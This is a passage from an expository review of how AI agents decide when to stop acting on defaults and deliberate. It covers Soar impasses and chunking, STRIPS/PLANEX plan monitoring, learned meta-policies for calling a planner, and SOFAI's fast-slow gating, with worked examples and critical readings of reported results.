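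The manual's running example has three blocks, A, B and C, lying side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six moves are possible at the start, since each block can go on either of the others, but only moving B onto C begins the shortest solution. The manual's own program marks all six moves as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. Without that marking, Soar has six acceptable moves and no way to choose between them, which is a tie. Different gaps in the rules would produce the other impasses:

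| Impasse | Cause | Example with the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Nothing separates the acceptable operators | Six possible moves and no comparisons |
| Conflict | Comparisons contradict each other | One rule ranks "B onto C" above "A onto B", and another ranks them the other way round |
| Constraint failure | Requirements contradict each other | One rule requires "B onto C" and another prohibits it |
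| No change (state) | No operator is available | No rule proposes a move |
| No change (operator) | Soar has selected an operator but can't carry it out | Soar selects "build the tower", but no rule breaks this into moves |

To resolve the tie, the program can try each move on an internal copy of the blocks. In the Soar tutorial, it evaluates each tied operator in a separate step. Putting A on B first is a dead end, because A has to come off again before B can go on C. Putting B on C leaves three possible moves, which produces a second tie inside the first subgoal. One of the three, A onto B, completes the tower, so the program rates "B onto C" as best, which resolves the impasse. *NL2GenSym* (2025), a project that uses language models to write Soar rules, notes that such nesting can in theory continue indefinitely.

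Soar's trigger has no threshold and does not depend on how much time or computation deliberation would take. Soar opens a subgoal for a tie between two trivial moves just as it does for a tie between two dangerous ones. Like the conflict signal in people, the trigger also does not fire when a bad response has no competitor. If the rules propose only one operator and do not rule it out, Soar selects it, however bad it is.

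Numeric preferences can also keep an agent from detecting a gap in its knowledge. Soar can attach these preferences to operators and adjust them by reinforcement learning. Operators that have them never tie with one another, because Soar uses the numbers to choose among them. According to the manual, the numbers can start at arbitrary values, so an agent that knows nothing about six moves can choose one without reaching an impasse.

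### Storing the answer as a rule

Soar can learn from each subgoal by *chunking*, which turns the result into a new rule, or *chunk*. According to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, when a subgoal produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the facts they used from the original situation. These facts become the conditions of the chunk, and the result becomes its action.

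For the blocks, the chunk might be a rule that if all three blocks are clear and the goal is A on B on C, then moving B onto C is best. The agent now follows this rule by default. The next time it meets this arrangement, the chunk fires, the tie doesn't arise, and Soar moves B at once.

Chunks can be very general. An arithmetic program that learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 of Soar learned only 8 in version 9.6, because the newer method replaces particular digits with variables wherever the reasoning allows. An agent can therefore use what it has learned on problems it has never seen, but one mistaken chunk can also prevent impasses across a much wider range of situations.

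A chunk is *over-general* if it applies where the original reasoning would not have occurred. This can happen when the reasoning depends on a fact that the agent recalls from long-term memory directly into the subgoal. Soar treats such a fact as local to the subgoal and leaves it out of the chunk's conditions.

Suppose a Soar agent drives the route to work. At the second junction it reaches an impasse, recalls that the street on the left is two-way, and decides to turn left. It might learn the chunk "at the second junction on the way to work, turn left." The town then makes the street one-way, and somebody updates the agent's memory. If the agent deliberated now, it would recall the new fact and go another way. But the chunk fires first, so there is no impasse, and the agent turns left without consulting its memory, like the driver who read about the change in the local paper and turned left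 anyway.

Soar's developers know of several such causes and have written filters that block some of the doubtful chunks, though the filters don't cover every known cause. One filter, which rejects any chunk whose reasoning relied on the absence of a fact within the subgoal, is so strict that some agents learn nothing when it is on. Chunking itself is off by default.

The procedure that detects an impasse is fixed rather than learned, but it uses only the preferences that the rules produce, and many of those rules are learned. The procedure can therefore fail because of what the agent has learned.

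### A prism that looked like a cube

In *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, Laird, Yager and colleagues describe Robo-Soar, an early system that used a robot arm and an overhead camera to line up small blocks. At first it reached a tie between options at almost every decision. It then waited for advice from a human, or searched through the options if none came. Chunking stored the results, and the robot could soon handle cubes without help.

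The researchers then gave the robot a triangular prism. From above, the prism looked like a cube with a line down the middle. The gripper had to close on the prism's two vertical faces because it slipped off the sloping ones. The rules the robot had learned on cubes did not account for the line, so it selected "approach" without reaching an impasse. The gripper came down at the wrong angle, closed and rose empty. The robot detected that the prism was still on the table only after the arm had moved out of the camera's way.

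At this point the trigger did work. The robot's gripper had never been closed and empty before, so the robot reached an impasse. But deliberation didn't help, because the robot simulated its options with the same knowledge that had produced the mistake. In the simulation, opening the gripper and approaching again led to success. Laird and colleagues report that without further help, the robot would have kept trying to pick up the block indefinitely.

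This fault is different from the one in the driving example. The manual defines a chunk as correct if it gives the same result as the original reasoning would, and Robo-Soar's chunks did. The mistake was in the model behind that reasoning, so if the researchers had deleted every chunk, the robot would have thought for longer and still missed the prism.

Repairing the robot was awkward because chunking only adds rules. Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, proposed correcting decisions and leaving the faulty rules in place. Once Robo-Soar detected an error, it added a dummy operator that was both better and worse than every other, which forced a conflict impasse at every decision. A human then pointed out that the gripper's angle relative to the line mattered. The robot learned a new rule that rotating the gripper is better than approaching when the gripper and the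 line are not aligned. The old rule still rated "approach" as best, but the new rule takes precedence because Soar, according to its current manual, eliminates operators that are worse than another before it looks for the best.

After the repair, the robot aligned its gripper with prisms straight away, but the repair depended on a person who knew which feature mattered. *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird et al., 1990) generalised the technique but still relied on guidance from outside. Laird and colleagues thought that a robot might find the relevant feature by experiment, but expected it to pick out many irrelevant ones too.

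### Checking the rest of a plan

Unlike Soar, which decides one step at a time, some systems prepare a whole plan and need a way to tell partway through whether it still makes sense. The classic example is STRIPS, a planner that researchers at SRI wrote for the robot Shakey. STRIPS also stored its plans for reuse, and *Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987) classed it with Soar as a system that learns by chunking.

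Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described the method in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972). STRIPS stored each plan in a *triangle table*. Each row belongs to a step and lists the conditions that step needs. The column shows where each condition comes from, either an earlier step or the initial situation. A step can rely only on what came before it, so the filled cells form a triangle.

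From this table, a second program called PLANEX could read off the conditions needed at any point for the *whole remainder* of the plan to work. Fikes and his colleagues called each such set of conditions a *kernel*. Here is a made-up plan for a robot in room 1 that has to fetch a box from room 2:

| Next step | Kernel |
|---|---|
| 1. Go through the door to room 2 | Robot in room 1, box in room 2, door open |
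| 2. Go to the box | Robot in room 2, box in room 2, door open |
| 3. Push the box through the door | Robot beside the box, box in room 2, door open |
| Finished | Box in room 1 |

PLANEX searches from the bottom for the first kernel that holds, then carries out the step beside it. Suppose someone has moved the box, so the robot is already beside it when it enters room 2. The kernel for step 3 holds, so the robot skips step 2. If the robot loses contact with the box while pushing, that kernel fails but the one for step 2 holds, so the robot goes back to the box.

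Suppose someone shuts the door while the robot is in room 2. A program that checked only the next step would carry on, because walking to the box doesn't require an open door. But every kernel before the last requires the door to be open, because step 3 needs it. No kernel holds, so PLANEX returns the problem to STRIPS for a new plan before any action has failed, provided that the robot can see the door.

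A kernel can also hold when it shouldn't. If the box is too heavy to move, then after a failed push the robot is still beside the box, the box is still in room 2 and the door is still open. PLANEX selects step 3 again, and nothing in the table would stop it from pushing forever. The robot is stuck in the same way as Robo-Soar with the prism. A count of failed attempts would end the loop, but the programmer would have to think of adding it as a separate signal.

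### When to reopen a decision

Even if a plan still works, a better option may turn up. But an agent that weighed every new option against its plans would never finish thinking. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack therefore argued that an agent's existing plans should act as a filter, so that it normally ignores options incompatible with them.

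Some of those options deserve attention, so Bratman, Israel and Pollack added a *filter override*, a quick test that runs alongside the filter and checks for signs of a serious problem or an unusual opportunity. An incompatible option that passes the test goes forward for deliberation. An agent is *cautious* if its test lets many options through and *bold* if it lets few through.

They distinguished cases by whether the override fires, whether deliberation changes or would have changed the plan, and whether it is worth its cost. The cases are easier to follow with numbers. Say that the driver has planned a route, the radio mentions another road, and she would lose two minutes by pulling over to think about it:

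| Override | Minutes the other road would save | Effect of thinking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 10 | Gains 8 minutes | Rightly cautious |
| Fires | 1 | Loses 1 minute, though she changes her plan | Wrongly cautious |
| Fires | 0 | Loses 2 minutes | Wrongly cautious |
| Silent | 0 | Would have lost 2 minutes | Rightly bold |
| Silent | 1 | Would have lost 1 minute | Rightly bold |
| Silent | 10 | Would have gained 8 minutes | Wrongly bold |

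In the second row, she finds a better road but would have done better not to look for one. In the fifth, she is right not to look, even though she misses a better road. Whether an agent changed its plan or missed a better one is therefore poor evidence of whether it should have deliberated.

The override has to be quick, so it can only respond to surface signs, such as the words "road closed" on the radio. If a designer doesn't foresee a kind of problem, the override won't include a sign for it, and the filter will screen out the option that would have solved it. Bratman and his co-authors left open how to set the override for a particular environment, which later researchers studied in a simulated world called Tileworld.

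### Explaining a surprise

PLANEX replans when its conditions fail, but always for the same goal. Agents designed for *goal-driven autonomy* can also choose a new goal when something unexpected happens. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha built such an agent for a navy simulation in 2010. The agent predicts what should follow from each action (the *expectation*) and compares this with what it observes. If there is a *discrepancy*, it looks for an *explanation* and uses it to decide whether to adopt a new goal.

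Suppose a supply ship expects to cover 20 kilometres in an hour but covers only 12. An agent that only replanned would calculate a later arrival time. But the delay could be due to a storm, which would be a reason to seek shelter, or a damaged engine, which would be a reason to seek repairs. The agent needs to know the cause before it can choose well.

Weber, Mateas and Jhala applied the idea to the strategy game StarCraft in 2010. They reported that their agent won 73% of its games against the game's built-in opponent and outranked 48% of the human players on a competitive server. The agent could handle surprises at the speed of a real game, but its win rate doesn't measure how much of its success came from responding to surprises rather than from sound ordinary play.

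The *metacognitive loop*, which Michael Anderson, Donald Perlis and colleagues developed in the 2000s, has three steps. The system *notes* that an expectation has failed, *assesses* how serious the failure is and *guides* itself to a response. They attached the loop to programs that learned from reward. If rewards stopped arriving as expected, the program could ignore the anomaly, explore more, or discard what it had learned and start again. The assessment matters because starting again makes sense after a large change but throws away mostly good knowledge after a small one.

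*Leveraging Conflict to Bridge Cognitive Reasoning and Generative Algorithms* (Raja, Leshchenko and Kim, 2023) proposes a version for agents with cameras. A generative model, a network that can produce images, predicts what the agent should see next. If the prediction is badly wrong, the agent takes a second look from a slightly different angle. It moves to slower reasoning only if the surprise persists. In the paper's example, an agent sees a meat dish on the table during dessert. If the dish is still there at second glance, the agent first searches its memory for a simple explanation, such as a cuisine with sweetened meat, and deliberates at length only if it finds none.

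A second look is an easy way to reduce false alarms. If one glance in twenty produced a false alarm, and the mistakes were independent, only one pair of glances in 400 would produce two. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because both glances rely on the same camera and the same model. Raja and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiments, and one of their open questions is how often the agent should check for a conflict.

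In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on "open-world novelty", in which evaluators changed the rules or physics of familiar games without warning and measured whether agents detected the change and recovered. This is a harder test than most in this field, because the agent's designers don't choose the change.

More recent work connects the older designs to language models. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) reviews which mechanisms have carried over, and describes Soar's impasse, subgoal and chunk as a single path from a failed choice to a new rule. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to generate Soar's rules. This could make Soar much easier to program, but it may also reduce the number of impasses that trigger deliberation. An impasse occurs where the rules run out or disagree, and a language model that readily writes a plausible rule for every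 case would leave fewer such places, even if some of those rules were wrong.

### Consistent but mistaken knowledge

All these triggers depend on something the system can represent. Soar needs a gap or a contradiction in its rules, PLANEX needs a listed condition to fail, and the metacognitive loop needs an expectation to compare with events. In the plan for fetching the box, suppose someone has just varnished the floor of room 1. The door is open, the box is where it should be, and every kernel holds in turn. The robot pushes the box through the door and across the wet varnish. It has met every expectation and achieved its goal, so it detects no discrepancy that would trigger deliberation.

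A programmer could add "floor dry" to the conditions, which would deal with varnish but not with a sleeping dog or a loose floorboard. Nobody can list everything that has to be true for an ordinary action to go well. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the *qualification problem*.

Broader expectations would catch more unfamiliar situations, but with more false alarms. If the driver on the newly one-way street expected the parked cars to face both ways, as they did last week, she might stop when they all faced her. But she would also stop on any morning when they happened to face the same way.

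## Reinforcement learning agents that learn when to plan

A programmer who writes an agent's expectations by hand has to foresee which signs of trouble will matter. With reinforcement learning, the trigger for planning can instead be a trained policy, like the default responses it interrupts. The agent tries planning in some situations and acting immediately in others, is penalized for the time each takes, and gradually learns which signs make planning worthwhile.

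### Planning as an action with a price

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a series of steps in which the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. To teach an agent when to plan, researchers add a second decision problem, called the *meta-level* problem. Its actions are ways of deciding what to do, and its rewards include a penalty for thinking.

The meta-policy of Labiosa and Hanna has four such actions. It can take one step with the reactive policy, or have the planner work out and carry out a short, medium or long plan. In most of their environments these plans are 5, 10 and 15 steps long. A reactive step earns a reward of −1, and a plan of $k$ steps earns

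$$\tilde r=-\alpha k-k,$$

where $\alpha$ is the time charged for planning each step, normally 0.5. A ten-step plan therefore costs 15 units of time, 5 for thinking and 10 for moving. There is no other reward, so the agent maximises its total by reaching the goal as quickly as possible.

Suppose the planner can reach the goal in ten steps. Acting at once is better if the reactive policy would take 12 steps, but planning is better if it would take 20. The break-even point is 15 steps, or one and a half times the length of the plan. The meta-policy learns from the rewards that followed its earlier choices, using a standard algorithm called PPO, without ever calculating this break-even point.

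### What the meta-policy observes

Labiosa and Hanna chose not to give the meta-policy the map or camera image that the reactive policy sees, because the meta-policy would then face the same distribution shift. It might learn that certain layouts call for a plan, but its choices would be unreliable in layouts it had never seen.

Instead, the meta-policy observes the reactive policy's uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same three values from its last few decisions. The uncertainty score has the further advantage of falling as the reactive policy improves, whereas a map would stay the same. All the values are also available without search, so the agent can decide whether to plan without planning first.

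For continuous movements, the uncertainty score is the variance of the four networks' proposals, as described earlier.

For example, suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. Two networks propose moving 0.2 to the left and two propose moving 0.2 to the right. The variance is 0.04, compared with 0 if all four agreed. The reactive policy acts on the average of the proposals, so it would go straight into the obstacle. The disagreement is therefore a good reason to call the planner.

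For discrete moves, the score is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities,

$$u(s)=-\sum_j \bar P(j)\log \bar P(j),$$

where $\bar P(j)$ is the average probability of move $j$. Suppose the only options are left and right. If all four networks give left a probability of 0.9, the score is about 0.33. If two of them give it 0.9 and the other two 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the score rises to 0.69.

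Networks can also agree on a bad action. In the continuous tasks, each network learned to copy the planner by minimising squared error. If the planner had gone left around some obstacles and right around similar-looking ones, each network would have learned the average, which is straight ahead. All four would then output an action that hits the obstacle, and the score would be near zero.

### Comparison with fixed strategies

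Labiosa and Hanna tested the meta-policy in five environments. Box Push is a small version of the puzzle Sokoban, with three boxes on a 6 × 6 grid. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In Fetch, a robot arm with seven joints has to reach around obstacles on a table. In Maze, the agent moves between squares, and in Navigation, it moves freely around objects.

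The table gives the average total reward per task. Numbers closer to zero are better. Each fixed strategy makes the same choice every time.

| Environment | Meta-policy | Always reactive | Always short plans | Always medium plans | Always long plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 |
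| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 |

The meta-policy did best in every environment. Its advantage over the best fixed strategy was large in Box Push and Fetch, but only about 8% in DoorKey and 4% in Navigation. In Box Push and Maze, an agent that always made short plans did worse than one that never planned, probably because short plans end before the difficult part of the problem.

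The comparison shows that switching is better than never switching. It doesn't show that the agent needs to learn when to switch, because it doesn't include an agent that plans whenever the uncertainty score passes a hand-set threshold.

In Box Push, 44% of the meta-policy's choices were reactive and 56% were long plans, and in Maze the split was also close to even. Labiosa and Hanna take this as a sign that the meta-policy can distinguish the half of the tasks that the reactive policy had learned from the half it hadn't. But a long plan in Box Push covers up to 15 moves, while a reactive choice covers only one, so an agent that reacted throughout half the tasks and planned throughout the rest would make far more reactive choices than planning ones. An even split would support their interpretation only if they calculated the percentages for each task before averaging them.

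### Which observations matter

To find out which observations the meta-policy needed, Labiosa and Hanna removed them one at a time and retrained it, so each row below is a separate meta-policy. The last column is the average of the four results other than Box Push.

| Removed | Average, all five environments | Average without Box Push |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −24.1 | −24.1 |
| Distance to goal | −25.7 | −26.9 |
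| Previous choice | −27.0 | −24.6 |
| Uncertainty score | −36.8 | −27.6 |
| History | −43.5 | −26.8 |

Removing the history seems to do the most harm, but nearly all of that harm comes from Box Push, where the result fell from −24.3 to −110.7. In the other four environments, removing the uncertainty score did slightly more harm than removing the history, though neither effect was severe. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that a meta-policy without the score can infer a substitute from its progress towards the goal. A robot that has moved for several steps without getting closer is probably in trouble, even if its networks are confident.

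Giving the meta-policy more information didn't always help. In Box Push it did better without the distance to the goal, at −20.9. In Sokoban-like puzzles an agent often has to move away from a goal to get behind a box, so the distance could well be misleading.

### The price of planning and the effect of practice

Labiosa and Hanna also varied the planning penalty $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 5. As $\alpha$ rose, the meta-policy planned less often, even in some cases where the reactive policy took a poor route. The proportions of short, medium and long plans hardly changed, and they interpret this as learning when to plan but not how long to plan for. But these proportions are averages over all five environments, and in most of them the meta-policy had settled on one main plan length. The averages would stay about the same if it used that length less often in each environment.

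Noise affected the length of plans more. With a little noise, long plans fell from roughly 20% of the meta-policy's choices to 5%. With more noise, the meta-policy planned slightly more often again, but used short and medium plans.

In the joint-training version described earlier, which covered only Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner until the meta-policy stopped planning. This teaches the reactive policy efficiently, because the agent calls the planner mostly where the reactive policy is weak and needs examples. But once planning stops, the reactive policy gets no new examples. If the world then changed but the networks still agreed, the uncertainty score would not restart planning. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the meta-policy could adapt if the reactive policy were getting worse.

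An agent that no longer calls a planner may still be planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban without a separate planner or world model. They trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity and found that it represented where each box would be pushed later in the game. In some puzzles the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. Changing these plans also changed what the agent did.

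The network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move and plays better with more rounds. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work by Guez and colleagues in which extra rounds also helped agents generalise. The boundary between a reactive policy and a planner is therefore less clear than it appears in the meta-level problem. A mapping from observations to actions can include some deliberation, which a meta-policy outside the network would treat as requiring no computation.

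### Tasks that the trigger has not met

Labiosa and Hanna used 20 tasks in each environment and trained the reactive policy on ten of them. The other ten were new to the reactive policy but not to the meta-policy, which trained on all 20. They describe no further tasks for testing the meta-policy. Their results show that an agent can learn where its reactive policy is weak among tasks it has practised, but not that it can recognise such weakness on new tasks.

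The meta-policy might have learned to recognise individual tasks. Outside Maze, each task has a single starting point and goal, so the starting distance and a few uncertainty scores could be enough to identify which of the 20 layouts it is. The agent could then memorise which layouts need a plan without learning anything general about uncertainty.

Hiding the raw state from the meta-policy is a sensible precaution because it makes such memorising harder. But the raw state still affects the meta-policy through the uncertainty score, because the networks that produce the score take the state as input. The precaution works only if a given score means the same thing in a new layout as it did in training.

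In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained their trigger on 10,000 randomly generated problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. At each step, their agent either runs its planner for a short time or takes the action that its current plan recommends. It has no separate reactive policy, so its default action also comes from the planner.

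Unlike Labiosa and Hanna, they include the raw state in the trigger's input. The trigger also receives a summary of the problem and of the planner's progress. They rely on varied training problems to make the trigger general.

In one environment, a robot crosses a radioactive area where stopping to think carries a larger penalty in some places than in others. In the example shown, the robot planned briefly at the start, waited until it reached a spot with little radiation, and planned for longer there. It planned only once more in the 80-step journey. In the other environment, a racing agent has two finish lines, and an obstacle may block the nearer one. The agent made a simple plan for the nearer line and planned in detail for the other only if it ran into the obstacle.

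Budd and colleagues measured each agent's excess cost, which is how much higher its cost was than that of an ideal agent that didn't need to think. The table compares each agent's excess cost with that of their own agent.

| Rival | Racetrack | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the benefit of one more planning step | 1.37 times | 2.4 times |
| Learns how long to plan, but only at the start | 1.30 times | 2.9 times |

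The best agent with a fixed ratio of planning to acting had 1.51 times the excess cost on the racetrack. Looking ahead seems to matter most where the penalty for planning varies, because an agent that considers only its next planning step can't decide to wait for a place where the penalty is lower.

This is better evidence of generalisation than Labiosa and Hanna's, but the new problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so the robot faced new radiation maps but no new kind of hazard. Budd and colleagues state that their method needs a representative set of training problems.

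### Changes the agent cannot see

*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) describes an older system for worlds that change during the agent's lifetime. Its simulated robots could not be reset after a mistake. A hopping robot had to match a target speed that changed without any signal, and a four-legged robot lost the use of a different joint every 2,000 steps.

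Their system has a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward from a given state. To judge a plan, it simulates $H$ steps and adds the value function's prediction for the state it ends in:

$$\hat J=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^H \hat V(s_H).$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\hat V$ is the predicted value, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. As $H$ grows, the agent goes from relying mainly on what it has learned to relying mainly on planning.

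Two signals determine $H$, with thresholds set by hand. One is disagreement within an ensemble of value functions. The other is the *Bellman error*, the squared difference between the value the ensemble predicts and the value the planner gets by simulating what happens next.

Lu and colleagues report that the Bellman error is high when the world changes but disagreement isn't. This makes sense for the hopping robot, which can't see the new target speed. Its value functions all learned from the old target, and the robot's state looks the same as before, so they go on agreeing about a value that is now wrong. Networks that share an outdated belief are in the same position as the driver on the newly one-way street. (Networks can also agree on the wrong goal, which is a harder case.)

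The Bellman error rises because the agent compares its old value estimates with an up-to-date simulation. Lu and colleagues gave the planner a perfect model of the world and updated it as soon as anything changed. Calculating the error also takes some simulation, which Labiosa and Hanna wanted to avoid in their trigger.

With this help, the system used about 12% as much planning as an agent that always planned in full, and did about as well or better on most tasks. An agent that used only a learned policy did well at hopping when it could see the target speed, with an average reward of 0.40 per step. When it couldn't, its average fell to −2.42, while the adaptive system stayed at 0.48. In mazes where the walls and goals kept changing and only reaching the goal earned a reward, the learned policy averaged −0.66, the full planner 0.58 and the adaptive system 0.69.

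### When the planner is wrong too

The planners of Labiosa and Hanna, Budd and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all had an accurate model of the world. Most real agents have to learn their model, often from the same experience as their reactive policy. A situation that is new to the policy is then likely to be new to the model too.

Labiosa and Hanna cite a 2023 study by Young and colleagues as evidence that learned models generalise better than reactive policies. That would justify planning in unfamiliar situations only if the model's advantage were large enough to outweigh the penalty for deliberating. In the earlier example, the task was worth 10, deliberation subtracted 0.5, and a change reduced the default's chance of success to 30%. If the change also reduced the planner's chance from 95% to 33%, deliberating would be worth 3.3 − 0.5 = 2.8 and acting at once 3.0, so the agent would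 do better not to plan even though the default would fail 70% of the time.

Errors in a model also build up over a plan. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, every prediction is right in 77% of five-step plans but only 46% of 15-step plans. Replanning after every step helps if the errors are random, but much less if the model makes the same mistake each time, as Robo-Soar did with the prism.

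A planner that looks only a few steps ahead relies on its value function to estimate what comes after, and when it compares two states, it can lose up to twice the value function's largest error. For example, suppose plan A leads to a state worth 10 and plan B to a state worth 7, and the value function can be wrong by up to 2. If it rates A at 8 and B at 9, the agent chooses B and loses 3. Lu and colleagues include this doubled error in their bound on how much a limited planner can lose in the long run. Planning further ahead makes the agent rely less on the value function but more on the model.

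A planner can still be useful with a poor model. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained agents to fly a spaceship past planets to a target by firing its engine once. The agent imagines firing the engine, uses a model to predict where the ship would end up, and adjusts. With five planets, the average error depended heavily on the model:

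| Model used for imagining | Lowest average error |
|---|---|
| None, the agent acts at once | 0.583 |
| Simple learned network | 0.375 |
| Learned network designed for interacting objects | 0.117 |
| The true simulation | 0.068 |

Even the simple network, a poor model, reduced the error by about a third. But the agent had trained with this model, so it could learn how to use the faulty predictions. During training, it could not have learned to handle errors that first appeared after a distribution shift.

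Hamrick and colleagues then added a *metacontroller*, which learned through reinforcement when to stop imagining and fire the engine. It received a penalty for each imagined attempt, and it imagined more attempts in harder cases. With the better learned model, its total loss, including the penalties, was typically 11% lower than that of the best agent with a fixed number of attempts.

When the metacontroller could also choose between the two learned models, it mostly used the more reliable one unless the penalty for using it was much larger. It learned this preference during training, so it could keep using the same model after a change made that model unreliable. The choice also brought little benefit, as only 9% of the metacontrollers trained with two models beat the best agent with a fixed number of attempts.

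To notice when its planner is unreliable, an agent needs a signal about the planner as well as the reactive policy. Labiosa and Hanna's uncertainty score covers only the reactive policy, so an agent can use it to decide when to plan but not to detect that the plan will be bad. They suggest using learned models with their own uncertainty as a next step. Budd and colleagues call the problem largely open, and say that a recent method for it works only on small problems without long sequences of decisions. The world model DeepJEPA learns when to refine its own predictions, but its estimate of how much refining will help also comes from training. An agent could measure the planner's uncertainty by how much an ensemble of world models disagrees, and compare it with the reactive policy's uncertainty, much as Daw and colleagues proposed for rats. But models that learned from the same experience could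 still agree on a wrong prediction.

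## Agents built from a fast system, a slow system and a gate

Labiosa and Hanna's meta-policy learned from reward when to call its planner. Other designers write the trigger by hand, as a separate component between a fast system and a slow one, and call it a *gate*. A hand-written gate is easier to inspect than a learned one and can work with a policy that someone else has trained. But the designer must choose its signal and threshold, and decide what the agent does while the slow system is working.

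### How SOFAI's gate works

SOFAI, the architecture with a fast solver, a slow solver and a supervising module, has an unusually explicit gate. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, print the rule it uses to cross a grid. The agent doesn't know where the goal is or which cells and moves carry penalties. The fast solver proposes each move, and the gate then goes through these steps:

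1. It computes its trust in the fast solver, which is the lower of two numbers: the solver's confidence in this move, and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint.
2. It accepts the move if trust is above a setting called *risk aversion*, between 0 and 1, and the trip so far has gone about as well as earlier trips to the same cell.
3. Otherwise it divides the time the slow solver is likely to need by the time left. If the result is above 1, there isn't enough time, so it accepts the fast move.
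4. Very occasionally it picks a solver at random, to keep gathering experience of both.
5. In all other cases it compares the expected gain with the cost.

The comparison in the last step is

$$\text{call the slow solver if}\quad G\ \ge\ \frac{t_{\text{slow}}}{t_{\text{left}}}-r,$$

where $G$ is the expected improvement in reward, rescaled so that it is comparable with the cost, and $r$ is a correction that the agent learns by *reflection*. In the version that *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes, the agent reflects after every 25 trips. It takes the most recent fifth of its stored trips, keeps each one up to the first move by the fast solver, and reworks the rest with the slow solver alone. If the reworked trips are better, $r$ rises and the gate opens more easily.

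Suppose the fast solver is 80% confident in a move, 90% of its past moves broke no constraint, and risk aversion is 0.85. Trust is 0.8, which is too low to accept the move at once. If the slow solver needs 200 milliseconds and 1,000 are left, it would use 0.2 of the remaining time. With a correction of 0.05, the gate calls the slow solver if the expected gain is at least 0.15. With only 400 milliseconds left, the slow solver would use 0.5 of the remaining time, so the agent deliberates less as its deadline approaches.

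### SOFAI on grids and planning problems

The researchers ran 500 trips on each of 10 random grids. The agent lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and earned 10 for reaching the goal.

| Solver | Average reward | Average moves | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −622 | 21.6 | 26 ms |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 11.5 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | −156 | 16.3 | 100 ms |

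SOFAI earned the best reward in less than half the slow solver's time. The slow solver took fewer moves than SOFAI, and the fast solver took less time, so the article's figures don't support its claim that SOFAI beat both solvers on every measure. After about 150 trips, the fast solver was making most of SOFAI's moves.

SOFAI did even better, scoring −122, when its fast solver made a quarter of its moves at random. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues explain that a solver that always repeats its best-known move can get stuck in a loop. When the fast solver moved entirely at random, SOFAI relied mostly on the slow solver and scored −213, about the same as the slow solver alone.

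Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and cut broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per trip. But at 1, trust can never exceed risk aversion, so the gate always compares gain and cost, and the fast solver's confidence has no effect. The main results seem to come from this setting, because both experiments have a reward of −122 with the same spread. The main results are therefore better evidence for comparing gain and cost than for using confidence as the signal.

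SOFAI did less well in a second set of experiments, in which Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues varied the gate's tolerance for below-average trips, the randomness of the fast solver and the use of reflection. The slow solver alone earned a better average reward than SOFAI in 59 of 60 combinations. SOFAI's more dependable benefit was saving time, since it was usually faster. It also broke fewer constraints when the fast solver made no random moves.

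A version of SOFAI for planning problems uses a different signal. Its fast solver is Plansformer, a language model that its developers fine-tuned to write plans. The gate simulates the proposed plan and calculates what share of the goals it achieves. If the share is below 100% and there is enough time, the gate calls a conventional planner, either FastDownward or LPG. This signal measures whether the plan works, not how confident the solver is, so no faulty plan gets through as an unnoticed mistake if the simulation is accurate. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* gives averages for 600 problems of six types, with a limit of 60 seconds for each solver:

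| System | Average time | Correct plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.2 s | 71% | 68% |
| FastDownward alone | 17.1 s | 76% | 76% |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 8.7 s | 84% | 81% |
| LPG alone | 0.7 s | 100% | 46% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.4 s | 100% | 76% |

FastDownward often ran out of time, so combining it with Plansformer and a gate made it faster and more often correct. LPG solved every problem and took less time on average than Plansformer, which was meant to be the fast solver. The only benefit of adding Plansformer and a gate to LPG was that more of the plans were optimal, because Plansformer's plans are usually optimal when they work.

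### Asking a language model when a policy is uncertain

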